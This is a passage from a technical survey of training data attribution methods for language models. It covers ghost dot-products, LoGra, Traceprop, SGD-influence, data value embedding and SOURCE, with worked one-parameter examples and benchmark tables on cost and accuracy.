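This avoids little work for a 2-by-2 matrix but a lot for a real layer. With 768 inputs and 768 outputs, each gradient has 589,824 entries, while the two short dot products take only 1,536 multiplications. Backpropagation already computes $a$ and $b$ for every sample when it computes the summed gradient, so no extra pass is needed. Adding the results over all the layers gives the exact dot product of the full gradients, so the Taylor expansion is still the only approximation in the first-order score.

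The method requires that each sample's loss not depend on the other samples in the batch. Batch normalization breaks this condition because it rescales each sample using averages over the batch, and Nautiyal (2026) warns in *Traceprop* against using the method with such layers. Language models mostly use layer normalization, which meets the condition because it works within a single sample.

### Token sequences

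A language model processes each sample as a sequence of $T$ tokens, so each layer has an input and an output gradient at every position. The sample's gradient is then the sum of $T$ outer products, and the dot product of two gradients runs over all pairs of positions:

$$\sum_{p=1}^{T} \sum_{r=1}^{T} (a_p^\top a'_r)(b_p^\top b'_r)$$

The program builds one $T \times T$ table for the inputs and another for the output gradients, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Doubling the sequence length $T$ makes these tables four times as large but doesn't change the size of the weight gradient. For long enough sequences, forming the weight gradients therefore takes less memory. Wang and colleagues put the crossover at $2T^2 = d_1 d_2$ for a layer with $d_1$ inputs and $d_2$ outputs.

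The paper's GPT-2 run used sequences of 1,024 tokens, for which the two tables hold about 2.1 million numbers. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has only 0.59 million weights, so by this rule forming its gradients directly is better. The output layer connects 768 inputs to a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and has some 38 million weights, so the ghost method is much better there. Either way, the calculation needs only one backward pass.

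### One pass for the scores and the update

The query isn't part of the training batch, so Wang and colleagues add it to the pass and backpropagate the sum of its loss and the batch's losses. This produces the query's inputs and output gradients alongside those of the training samples.

However, the gradient of that sum includes the query's gradient, and using it for the update would train the model on its validation data. To avoid this, the program keeps the inputs and output gradients from the pass and adds up the outer products for the training samples only. The result is the ordinary training gradient, so computing the scores doesn't change the model.

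Every query has to go through the network at every step because its gradient changes as the parameters change. Adding one query to a batch of 16 increases the computation per step by about 6%, but adding 100 queries would increase it to over seven times the original amount.

These techniques come from differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one sample. The program scales down any sample's gradient that is longer than a set limit, then adds random noise to the update. To apply the limit, it needs the length of every sample's gradient. The squared length is the gradient's dot product with itself, so for one linear layer it is $(a^\top a)(b^\top b)$. *Opacus* (2021), a paper on a software library for private training, credits Goodfellow with a method based on these lengths that works only for fully connected layers.

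*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) extended the idea to token sequences and named it ghost clipping, because it never forms the per-sample gradients. On a GPU with 24 GB of memory, ghost clipping could train GPT-2-large, while software that formed each sample's gradient couldn't fit even one sample at a time. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) extended it to the convolutional layers common in image models.

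Ghost clipping takes two backward passes, one to find the gradient lengths and another to compute the rescaled update. According to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), Bu and colleagues reduced this to one pass with a "book-keeping" technique. Wang and colleagues adapted that technique to leave the query out of the update.

### The extra pass for the second-order score

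The second-order score also needs $g_z^\top H_q v$, where $v = \sum_{j \in B_t} g_j$ is the summed gradient of the batch. The Hessian $H_q$ is the derivative of the query's gradient, so with $v$ held constant,

$$H_q v = \nabla_\theta \big( g_q^\top v \big)$$

The quantity in brackets is a single number, the sum of the query's ghost dot-products with the samples in the batch. Computing its gradient takes one more backward pass, which covers the whole batch because $v$ is the same for every sample.

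Wang and colleagues show that $H_q v$ also breaks down into outer products within each layer, so multiplying it by a sample's gradient also takes only small dot products. They call the result the ghost gradient-Hessian-gradient product. Its derivation is longer because a layer's weights affect the query's gradient both when the inputs pass forward through them and when the error signals pass back.

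### What it costs in time and memory

Wang and colleagues timed the methods while training GPT-2 on one NVIDIA A100, a data-center GPU with 80 GB of memory:

| Method | Training samples per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no scores | 76.2 |
| First-order scores, ghost method | 70.5 |
| Second-order scores, ghost method | 34.4 |
| First-order scores, separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order scores, separate gradients | 1.8 |

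First-order scoring reduces throughput by about 7%, and second-order scoring makes training take a little over twice as long. Based on Wang and colleagues' figures, first-order scoring is 17 times faster than the naive method and second-order scoring is 19 times faster, although they write that both are more than 30 times faster.

The gain is still large enough to make scoring practical. Their GPT-2 run took about four days. At the rates in the table, first-order scoring would add about eight hours with the ghost method, while computing separate gradients would make the run last more than ten weeks. Both ghost timings are for scores that treat the optimizer as SGD, but Ding and colleagues report about 95% of normal throughput for a version adapted to Adam.

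Memory can be a tighter limit than time. The GPU has to hold the batch, the query, and the inputs and output gradients used in the calculation all at once. When a batch doesn't fit, developers use gradient accumulation. They split the batch into smaller parts, process them one after another with the same parameters, and update the parameters after adding up all the gradients.

Splitting a batch into parts for gradient accumulation leaves the first-order scores unchanged, since each one depends only on a single sample and the query. But either the query must go through the network again with each part, or its inputs and output gradients must stay in memory. With parts of four samples, repeating the query adds 25% more work. Second-order scores are harder to handle because the second pass can't start until every part has contributed to $v$. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that accumulation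 may slow the method down, and they leave large batches to future work. Their timings come from a small model on one GPU, so the overhead could be quite different in a run spread over thousands of GPUs.

### Queries that arrive after training

The main restriction on the ghost method is that developers must choose their queries before training starts, because the program computes the dot products during each step and then discards the inputs and output gradients. Wang and colleagues point out that validation data is often available in advance, such as when developers use public benchmarks or must meet regulatory requirements. Such data is enough for finding harmful training data, but it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an answer a model gave after release, or a copyright owner who objects to one.

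For such cases, Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the scores from saved checkpoints. This has the same problems as TracInCP, including that the scores depend on the choice of checkpoints.

The alternative is to store the training samples' gradients and compare them with queries later. Storing them in full is out of the question for a large model: at 16 GB each, the gradients of a million samples would take up 16 petabytes. Random projection makes them much smaller. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix $P$, which has $k$ rows, where $k$ is far smaller than the number of parameters:

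$$(P g_z)^\top (P g_q) \approx g_z^\top g_q$$

The estimate is correct on average over random choices of $P$, and its typical error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the product of the two gradients' lengths, or 1.6% for $k = 4{,}096$. Nautiyal also gives a worst-case bound for this $k$ and 100,000 samples, under which very likely no pair is off by more than 21% of that product. These errors matter most for weakly related pairs. Their gradients are nearly perpendicular, so the true dot product is also small compared with the product of the gradients' lengths.

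The projection matrix is a problem in itself. For a model with 8 billion parameters and $k$ of about 4,000, Choe and colleagues calculate that it would take up 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGra, uses the same structure as the ghost dot-product to avoid this. It projects each layer's inputs and output gradients separately, with two small matrices, and takes the outer product of the results:

$$(P_a a)(P_b b)^\top$$

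For a sequence, LoGra adds up these products over the token positions. It never forms the full gradient, and its projection matrices take up only about 1 GB.

Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text. The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. A single A100 processed up to 4,696 tokens per second, so preparing the whole set would take about 59 hours. After that, the GPU could score 79,000 sample-query pairs per second. EK-FAC, an influence-function method that has to recompute the full training gradients for each group of queries, scored 12 pairs per second.

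Storage was the bottleneck. At the same rate, Llama 3's full training set of about 15 trillion tokens would need more than 50 petabytes.

To measure the drop in quality, Choe and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between predicted and observed query losses when the model is retrained many times on random subsets of the data. On three small benchmarks, LoGra scored slightly lower than EK-FAC and clearly higher than the other methods, including plain gradient dot products. LoGra solves the storage problem for in-run attribution, but Choe and colleagues tested it only on gradients from the finished model, not on gradients from the training run. They also combined those gradients with an inverse Hessian, as in a classical influence function.

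### Storing gradients during the run

Traceprop, which Nautiyal released in 2026, saves projected gradients during the backward pass that training already runs. It also collects the statistics for an approximate inverse Hessian, so later queries don't require another pass over the training data.

Nautiyal compared the training time added by Traceprop with that added by LogIX, which implements LoGra and can also run during training. Both tools recorded fine-tuning runs that used LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. On Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, Traceprop added 2.6% to training time and the fastest LogIX setting added 10.7%. On Pythia-6.9B, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. The two models used different number formats, so the increase doesn't show how the overhead grows with model size.

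A lighter version of Traceprop records only the last block of layers and skips the Hessian statistics. It stores 2 KB per sample, or 2 GB for a million samples, and added at most about 1% to training time on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. All of these figures are lower because LoRA's matrices are small. Pretraining updates every weight, so its overhead could be higher.

The evidence on quality is much weaker. On a small transformer trained from scratch, Traceprop had an LDS of 0.641 and LogIX 0.639, a difference well within the noise. But Nautiyal computed these scores from the finished model's gradients too. Only one test, a GPT-2 fine-tuning run, compared those with gradients saved during training. The saved gradients had an LDS of 0.087 (standard deviation 0.05) and the final ones 0.031 (standard deviation 0.07), so the saved gradients were probably no worse, but the test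 can't show that they were better. On Pythia-160M, every method had an LDS of 0.07 or less, too low to tell them apart. Nautiyal lacked the resources to retrain the larger models hundreds of times, so there is no measure of quality at the scale of the speed results.

Saving the samples' gradients also solves only half of the problem. The step-wise formula multiplies two gradients taken at the same parameters $\theta_t$, but by the time a late query arrives, those parameters are gone unless the developer saved them. With only the final model to hand, the closest available product is

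$$\eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, q)^\top \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

This estimates how much the sample's change to the parameters at step $t$ would lower the final loss if that change lasted unaltered until the end of training. It no longer divides up the fall in loss at step $t$. Later steps do alter the change, so *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* introduces data value embedding, which also stores projected gradients but corrects them for the effect of those steps.

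## What becomes of a sample's effect after the step that used it?

When a sample changes the parameters, every later step starts from the changed values. Those steps can shrink the change, leave it the same size or enlarge it. Only propagated scores account for this.

Most of them try to estimate TSLOO. To measure it exactly, take a run that used sample $z$ at step $s$, go back to that step and repeat the rest of the training without $z$. The parameters $\theta_s$, the other samples in the batch and all the later batches stay the same. If the original run ends at $\theta_T$ and the repeated one at $\theta'_T$, then

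$$\mathrm{TSLOO}_s(z, q) = \ell(\theta'_T, q) - \ell(\theta_T, q)$$

If a run uses the same text twice, each use gets its own score.

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara introduced the idea in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019). They called the quantity SGD-influence and defined it by leaving the sample out of every step that used it. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the name TSLOO in their paper on data value embedding, leave it out of only one step. The two definitions agree for a run that makes a single pass over the data. Later papers use "SGD-influence" mainly for the formula that Hara and colleagues derived to estimate the quantity.

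Both definitions hold the later data fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing a sample then changes the path of training but not the data used in later steps. Holding the data fixed suits a run over a fixed text collection, but it would miss part of the effect in reinforcement learning, where the model's behaviour partly determines its future training data.

### Following a small change through the run

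Repeating the rest of the run for every sample takes almost as much compute as ordinary leave-one-out retraining. Hara and colleagues instead calculate what would happen if the sample counted slightly less.

Suppose the weight of $z$ at step $s$ drops from 1 to $1 - \epsilon$. The step then ends at

$$\theta_{s+1}(\epsilon) = \theta_{s+1} + \epsilon\, \eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

so the parameters shift by $\delta_{s+1} = \eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$ per unit of $\epsilon$. The next step starts from the shifted parameters, where the batch has a slightly different gradient. To first order, a shift of $\delta_k$ changes the gradient of batch $B_k$ by $H_k \delta_k$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the batch's summed loss at $\theta_k$. SGD subtracts $\eta_k$ times the gradient, so after step $k$ the shift is

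$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k - \eta_k H_k \delta_k = (I - \eta_k H_k)\, \delta_k$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Repeating this for every later step gives the shift in the final parameters. Removing the sample completely corresponds to $\epsilon = 1$, and a dot product with the query's gradient turns the shift into a change in loss:

$$\mathrm{SGDI}_s(z, q) = \eta_s\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, q)^\top (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1} H_{s+1})\, \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

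Each factor in brackets is the effect of one later step on the shift. Along a direction in which the batch's loss has curvature $\lambda$, the step multiplies the shift by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If the curvature is positive and the learning rate is not too large, the shift shrinks, because the batch pulls the parameters towards the same place with or without the sample's contribution. After 1,000 steps, about 0.004% of the shift is left if $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01 at every step, and about 90% if it is 0.0001. Negative curvature makes the shift grow. A sample's lasting effect therefore lies mostly in directions that the later data hardly constrain.

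### Two identical samples

A run with one parameter and two steps can show how much propagation changes the scores. The parameter starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. Each step uses one sample with loss function $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 2)^2$, and the query has the same loss function. The gradient is $\theta - 2$, so the early sample moves the parameter from 0 to 1 and the late sample moves it from 1 to 1.5. The query's loss falls from 2 to 0.5 and then to 0.125.

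The step-wise credits are 1.5 for the early sample and 0.375 for the late one. They add up to 1.875, the total decrease in loss.

If the run leaves out the early sample, the late sample moves the parameter from 0 to 1. The parameter also ends at 1 if the run leaves out the late sample instead. In both cases the query's loss is 0.5 instead of 0.125, so each sample's TSLOO is the difference, 0.375.

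SGD-influence gives each sample a score of 0.25. The query's gradient at the final parameter is −0.5. The late sample's gradient was −1, so its score is $0.5 \times (-0.5) \times (-1) = 0.25$. The early sample's gradient was −2, but the later step multiplies its shift by $1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, so its score is $0.5 \times (-0.5) \times 0.5 \times (-2) = 0.25$. Removing either sample moves the final parameter by 0.5, which the formula computes exactly. The missing 0.125 is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5^2$, the term from the curvature of the query's loss, which a first-order estimate leaves out. In a real network, the computed shift is also approximate because the Hessians change with the parameters.

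### Dividing the loss or removing the sample

The example supports Garima and colleagues' objection that leave-one-out undervalues duplicated data. The two TSLOO scores add up to 0.75, but removing both samples would reduce the improvement by 1.875. If payments were based on TSLOO, someone who supplied both copies would be paid for only 40% of their contribution.

Defenders of TSLOO want to know how removing a sample would change the final model, and step-wise credit is a poor guide to that. It gives the early sample four times as much credit as the late one, although the model would have ended up in the same place without either. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, say it is unclear how the checkpoint version of TracIn relates to removal. Wang and colleagues think a sample's score should drop when similar data follows.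 In their example, if many later texts cover quantum computing, the model would have learned the subject without an early text about it, so that text matters less to the final model than if it were one of only a few.

The better score depends on the purpose. Predicting the effect of deleting a document requires something like TSLOO. But TSLOO scores generally don't add up to the total, and dividing a payment requires scores that do. Step-wise credits are not obviously a fair basis for payment either, since the early sample gets its larger share only because it came first.

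In-Run Data Shapley doesn't settle the question because the choice of utility remains open, even if, as Wang and colleagues argue, the Shapley value removes the ambiguity about which attribution framework to use. Their utility starts each step from the checkpoint that the full data produced. For the late sample alone, that means starting at 1, so its utility is 0.375. A model trained only on the late sample would start at 0 and move to 1, and its loss would fall by 1.5.

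If the utilities came from separate training runs instead, either sample would have a utility of 1.5 alone and contribute 0.375 when added to the other. Averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.9375. These values satisfy the same axioms as In-Run Data Shapley and treat the two copies equally, but computing them for real data would require an enormous number of training runs.

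| Score | Early sample | Late sample | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-wise credit, also exact In-Run Data Shapley | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| TSLOO | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| SGD-influence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value from separate runs | 0.9375 | 0.9375 | 1.875 |

Jiachen Wang is the first author of both the In-Run Data Shapley paper and the data value embedding paper, so the dispute is not simply between rival groups. In the data value embedding paper, he and his co-authors criticise In-Run Data Shapley for needing the queries in advance, but not for ignoring later steps.

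### The original algorithm

Hara and colleagues compute SGD-influence by going through the run backwards. During training, the program saves the parameters, the learning rate and the list of samples at every step. Afterwards, it sets a vector to the query's gradient at the final model and goes through the steps from last to first. At each step $k$, it takes the dot product of the vector with each sample's gradient to score the samples, then multiplies the vector by $I - \eta_k H_k$. As in the second-order score, the product of a Hessian and a vector takes only one extra backward pass.

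In the example, the vector starts at −0.5, which gives the late sample a score of 0.25. Multiplying the vector by 0.5 changes it to −0.25, which also gives the early sample a score of 0.25.

One sweep scores every training sample for one query. Each further query needs another sweep, and the computation grows with the length of the run, as it does for training. Storage is the bigger problem. In *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (2021), Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira calculated that a network with 1.2 MB of parameters would need 38.6 GB of storage for 20 epochs on MNIST. A model with a billion parameters takes up 2 GB in 16-bit numbers, so saving its parameters at 100,000 steps would require 200 terabytes. Bae and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had applied the full procedure to a model with more than about 300,000 parameters,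 although Ilyas and Engstrom have since computed the propagated derivative exactly for much larger models.

Hara and colleagues also tried going back through only the last epoch, which cuts the storage in the MNIST example to 1.9 GB but ignores everything the sample did earlier. Suzuki and colleagues save only the final parameters and use them in place of the parameters at each step of that epoch, reasoning that these differ little. When they tested their version by deleting the lowest-scoring samples, accuracy improved, but that doesn't show how close the scores are to the effect of removal.

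Hara and colleagues did make that comparison, using training sets small enough that they could repeat the run without each sample in turn. They drew 200 samples at a time from Adult (census records), 20 Newsgroups (online posts) and MNIST. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, and they repeated the experiment 100 times with different samples. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

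| Dataset | Logistic regression: SGD-influence | Logistic regression: influence function | Network: SGD-influence | Network: influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence did better in every case, but only modestly better than the influence function for two of the three networks. A tau of 0.45 means it put about 72% of pairs in the right order. The networks had two hidden layers of eight units and trained for only 100 steps, so this result is not encouraging for large models.

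The test also slightly favors the estimates. Hara and colleagues multiplied the true change in parameters by the query's gradient instead of measuring the true change in loss, which leaves out the curvature of the query's loss. By this measure, the estimates of 0.25 in the one-parameter example would count as perfect.

### Samples that appear in several epochs

When a run uses a sample several times, Hara and colleagues estimate the effect of each use separately and add up the results. Shi, Yang and colleagues object in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution* (2025) that this method treats the effects in different epochs as independent.

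To see why that is wrong, suppose the two samples in the one-parameter example are the same sample, used in two epochs. Removing it from both leaves the parameter at 0 instead of 1.5. Removing it from either epoch alone shifts the endpoint by only 0.5, so the separate effects sum to 1.0, a third less than the true shift. The sum falls short because, without the first use, the second would move the parameter from 0 to 1 instead of from 1 to 1.5, so removing the second use as well shifts the endpoint by 1, not 0.5.

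Shi and colleagues' alternative, Accumulative SGD-influence, accumulates the effect over the run. In the example, removing the first use shifts the parameter by −1. The separate estimates halve this shift in the second epoch because training on the sample again moves the parameter back towards 2. But if the sample is missing from the second epoch too, the shift stays at −1, and withholding the second update adds −0.5, for the correct total of −1.5.

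This correction makes no difference to pretraining that uses each text once. It could matter for fine-tuning, where developers often train on a small dataset several times.

### One stored vector per sample

Hara and colleagues' algorithm is expensive because it carries each query backwards through the whole run. Wang and colleagues carry the training samples forwards to the final model instead. In the SGD-influence formula, the query appears only through its gradient at the final parameters. Everything else depends on the training run alone and forms one vector for each use of a sample, its data value embedding:

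$$v_s(z) = \eta_s\, (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1} H_{s+1})\, \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

This vector estimates how the final parameters would change if the run left out $z$ at step $s$. Once a developer has stored these vectors, they can score a new query, even one chosen after training, by computing one gradient and taking its dot product with each vector.

The Hessians are still a problem, and Wang and colleagues approximate each one with the gradients of the samples in the batch:

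$$H_k \approx \sum_{z' \in B_k} g_{z'}\, g_{z'}^\top$$

where $g_{z'}$ is the gradient of $z'$ at the step that used it. They arrive at this formula for the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for language models, by dropping a term that contains the second derivatives of the model's predicted probability. They call it the generalized Gauss-Newton approximation. The usual Gauss-Newton matrix averages over all the answers the model considers possible, while theirs uses only the correct answer, so it is cruder.

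With this approximation, multiplying by $I - \eta_k H_k$ subtracts a multiple of each later sample's gradient. What then happens to that gradient in the rest of the run is already known, because it is the later sample's own embedding. The embeddings therefore satisfy

$$v_s(z) = \eta_s\, g_z - \eta_s \sum_{k=s+1}^{T-1} \sum_{z' \in B_k} (g_{z'}^\top g_z)\, v_k(z')$$

A sample's embedding starts as its own update. The formula then subtracts the embedding of each later sample, in proportion to how similar the two samples' gradients are. So an early text about quantum computing loses influence when more texts on the subject follow.

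In the one-parameter example, the late sample's embedding is its own update, $0.5 \times (-1) = -0.5$. The early sample's update was $-1$ and the dot product of the two gradients is 2, so its embedding is $-1 - 0.5 \times 2 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$. Both scores are again 0.25. The exact agreement is a coincidence, because the squared gradient equals the true curvature of 1 at $\theta = 1$ but would have been 4 at $\theta = 0$.

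The calculation runs backwards from the last step. It keeps a running matrix $M$, the sum of $v_k(z')\, g_{z'}^\top$ over all later samples, so it can compute each embedding as $\eta_s (g_z - M g_z)$ without revisiting those samples. Two further approximations make this feasible for a language model. The program saves randomly projected gradients during training, with 1,024 numbers per layer in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and uses them for the whole calculation. It also keeps a separate matrix for each layer, which ignores how a shift in one layer changes the gradients of the others. Wang and colleagues justify this by saying that interactions within a layer tend to dominate. They have no theoretical guarantee for the projected embeddings.

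Wang and colleagues split the training run into several stretches, run the backward calculation on them in parallel, and join the results using a matrix stored for each stretch. This also shows how strongly a sample affects each intermediate checkpoint, not just the final model.

### Accuracy and cost of the embeddings

Wang and colleagues bound the error of the propagated parameter shift, and their bound doesn't grow with the length of the run. They assume that the learning rate at step $t$ is $C/\sqrt{Tt}$ for some constant $C$ and that the curvature shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$. Hara and colleagues' earlier bound for nonconvex losses grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

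With that schedule, the learning rates add up to about $2C$ however long the run is, so a longer run can't take the parameters any further. A longer run has a smaller learning rate at each step, so a single sample shifts the parameters less, but the error bound stays the same. For a long enough run, the bound is larger than the sample's effect, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is better than assuming no effect. In experiments, Deng and colleagues found that the error grows with the learning rate and with the number of remaining steps.

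The direct evidence comes from small image classifiers. Wang and colleagues trained on a tenth of MNIST with plain SGD and chose 100 images at random. They then repeated the run with each image removed, either from only the last epoch or from every epoch, keeping the batch order fixed. For a small convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the embedding scores' Spearman correlation with the true effect was 0.818 for removal from the last epoch and 0.682 for removal from every epoch. Correlations were also high for a simpler fully connected network, while influence functions had almost no correlation with the true effect.

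These are good results, but the conditions favoured the method. The effect of removing a sample from the last epoch passes through at most one epoch of later steps. The correlation was lower when the test included earlier uses, as one would expect if errors build up over those steps. The test on the fully connected network also used full gradients without projection, so it did not cover the compressed version that a language model needs.

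Wang and colleagues compared their method with LoGra on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile. On one A100, their method computed embeddings for 668 samples per second, while LoGra prepared 42. Their method needed 0.84 GB of memory for this stage, compared with 63.6 GB for LoGra. The two methods used almost the same amount of storage, 171 GB and 170 GB, and scored queries at almost the same speed.

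The comparison is too favorable to data value embedding in one respect. LoGra needs time and memory to compute gradients on the finished model, while data value embedding saves gradients during training, at a peak of 64.6 GB. Wang and colleagues don't count this as extra time because they write the gradients to disk in the background. A developer who didn't save gradients during training can't use the method as described. In that case, Wang and colleagues suggest estimating them from checkpoints, which brings back the assumptions of TracInCP.

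### Three phases of influence

Wang and colleagues used the embeddings to find out which parts of the Pythia-410M run had the most effect on the final model. The query was the Pile's validation set, and they averaged the scores within each training batch. The results fell into three phases:

- High-impact warmup: samples at the very start, in less than 4% of the run, had exceptionally high scores.
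- Low-impact basin: scores were much lower through the early and middle part of training.
- Gradual ascent: after that, the later a sample came, the higher its score.

Their explanation follows from the formula. Gradients are large at the start, so early samples make large updates. The gradients then shrink quickly, as do the approximate Hessians, which are sums of products of gradients, so later steps don't reduce the early updates enough to cancel their initial advantage in size. Samples in the basin lose much of their effect because their gradients are of ordinary size and much of the training is still to come. Late samples lose little because few steps follow them.

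The low scores in the basin don't necessarily mean that the model has lost the information. The scores fall most when the later data is similar, so they may mean that other samples would have supplied the same information. This pattern resembles catastrophic forgetting, but in catastrophic forgetting a model loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something different.

A smaller experiment shows the effect on individual texts. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their query was a copy of one training passage, about a military video game. After the first epoch, a passage about war history ranked above the game passage, even though the query was a copy of the latter, because the game passage had come up in training during the basin. After the second and third epochs, the game passage ranked first.

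The height of the first peak may be exaggerated. Wang and colleagues divided each batch's score by its learning rate, which starts close to zero and rises over the first 2,000 steps. The scores therefore show influence per unit of learning rate, and the earliest samples had a much smaller actual effect than the scores suggest. The run also used AdamW, while the formula describes SGD. AdamW rescales gradients, so large early gradients don't produce correspondingly large updates. Some of the peak could come from this mismatch, although the overall pattern has some support from a test in which Wang and colleagues selected training data only during certain phases.

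The pattern also depends on where training starts. It appeared again in GPT-2 models trained from scratch on the Pile and on WikiText-103. When training continued from an already pretrained GPT-2, there was no gradual ascent on the Pile, but there was on WikiText-103, which the paper attributes to overfitting on a small dataset.

Averages over whole batches can hide the effects of individual samples. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* predicts that one sample's influence on another can change sign during training and peak sharply when the model moves between stages of learning. The paper confirms this in a toy model and reports similar changes between tokens in language models. A sample that helps with a query at one checkpoint may therefore hurt at another.

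### Averaging over segments of the run

Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, needs only a handful of checkpoints and no gradients saved during training. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian are constant within each one, and that the random variation at different steps is independent. These assumptions let it replace thousands of separate factors with one short formula per segment.

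Consider a segment of $K$ steps with an average learning rate of $\bar\eta$, and a direction in which the average loss has curvature $\sigma$. If the run used a sample $j$ steps before the end of the segment, a fraction $(1 - \bar\eta\sigma)^j$ of its shift remains. SOURCE doesn't ask when the run used the sample but averages over all possible times. In a training set of $N$ samples, this means multiplying the sample's average gradient in that direction by

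$$\frac{\bar\eta}{N} \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} (1 - \bar\eta\sigma)^j \approx \frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{1 - e^{-\bar\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

Each later segment then shrinks the result by its own factor of $e^{-\bar\eta K \sigma}$, using that segment's learning rate, length and curvature.

In steep directions the fraction approaches $1/\sigma$, the factor that the inverse Hessian contributes to an influence function. In flat directions it approaches $\bar\eta K$, the sum of the learning rates, as if later steps had no effect on the shift. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, both methods give a factor of almost exactly 1 for a direction with curvature 1. For a curvature of 0.01, the influence function gives 100 and SOURCE gives 9.5. The influence function assumes that training has finished in every direction, but 100 steps make little progress in such a flat one.

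With only one segment, SOURCE is close to an ordinary influence function with damping, a constant added to the Hessian to keep its inverse stable. People usually tune this constant by hand, but Bae and colleagues derive a value of $1/(\bar\eta K)$. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves that the propagated effect of a sample's weight converges to the influence function when training settles into a local minimum. Propagation should therefore matter most for runs that stop before that point, which include most pretraining runs.

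Because SOURCE averages over the order of the data, it doesn't estimate TSLOO. It can tell pretraining data from fine-tuning data if they belong to different segments, but two copies of a text in the same segment always get the same score. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments, which takes about six times as much computation as one influence-function calculation with the same approximate Hessian. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment takes three times as much.

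SOURCE was tested on regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling, with models of up to 120 million parameters. Using checkpoints from a single run, it had a higher LDS than TracIn, influence functions and TRAK, a method that uses randomly projected gradients. When each method's scores were averaged over ten trained models, SOURCE still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

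SOURCE's advantage was larger in settings where influence functions should work poorly. Bae and colleagues trained some models for just three epochs on data with many wrong labels or target values. SOURCE did better than both TracIn and influence functions on these models. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better than it on models closer to convergence. Bae and colleagues also trained models on one dataset and then on another, and asked how the first affected the final predictions. In these settings, SOURCE with one training run usually beat the other methods with ten.

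Another comparison suggests that how a method treats later steps is part of the reason. Hydra, an earlier method, sets all the Hessians to zero, so it assumes that every sample's shift reaches the final model unchanged. On a clothing-image task, Bae and colleagues found that approximating the Hessian accurately was important for good results.

All the methods, including SOURCE, did badly at predicting the effect of removing a single training point, and their correlations with retraining dropped sharply. Bae and colleagues see this as evidence that leave-one-out retraining is an unreliable way to judge attribution methods, and they rely on removing larger groups of samples instead.

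## What counts as the right answer, and how is agreement with it measured?

The poor correlations that Bae and colleagues found when they removed single samples could have come from bad scores or a noisy test. To find out which, we first have to decide what a score should match, and researchers use six different reference answers. In the table, a seed is the number that determines a run's random choices.

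| Reference answer | How to obtain it | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Loss change at one step | Compute the query's loss before and after one update | The formula describes that update correctly |
| TSLOO | Repeat the rest of the run without the sample at one step | The score predicts one sample's effect on this final model |
| Subset retraining, fixed seed | Retrain on random subsets with the original random choices | Sums of scores predict how this model would have differed without groups of samples |
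| Subset retraining, many seeds | Repeat each retraining with new random choices and average | Sums of scores predict the average result of the training procedure |
| Shapley values from retraining | Add samples in many random orders and retrain after each addition | The scores are fair shares of what the procedure gains from the data |
| Indirect tests | Search for planted errors, or delete the top-ranked samples and retrain | The ranking is useful for that task |

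### One step or the whole run

The loss change at one step is the reference answer that takes the least compute, and in-run scores match it very well, as the earlier tests on MNIST and GPT-2 showed. But even perfect agreement with it is no evidence of how samples affect the final model. In the earlier run with two identical samples, the step-wise credits matched the loss changes exactly but poorly predicted the effect of removing a sample.

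Nguyen and colleagues found the same gap in a real network. On their set of 150 digits, they measured two effects of each training image on each test image's loss: the change after one extra training step on the training image, and the average change after retraining without it. Influence functions correlated considerably with the effect of the extra step, as did a form of TracIn that averages gradient dot products over the last few checkpoints. Neither correlated with the effect of retraining. The network was tiny, and the experiment doesn't cover TSLOO because the retraining effects were averaged over different starting parameters.

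TSLOO is the most direct test for a score meant to explain one model, but each sample requires its own partial rerun. If some steps affect the final model far more than others, a method could get a high correlation over the whole run just by identifying those steps. Deng and colleagues therefore also compute the correlation within each step, which shows whether a method can rank samples from the same batch.

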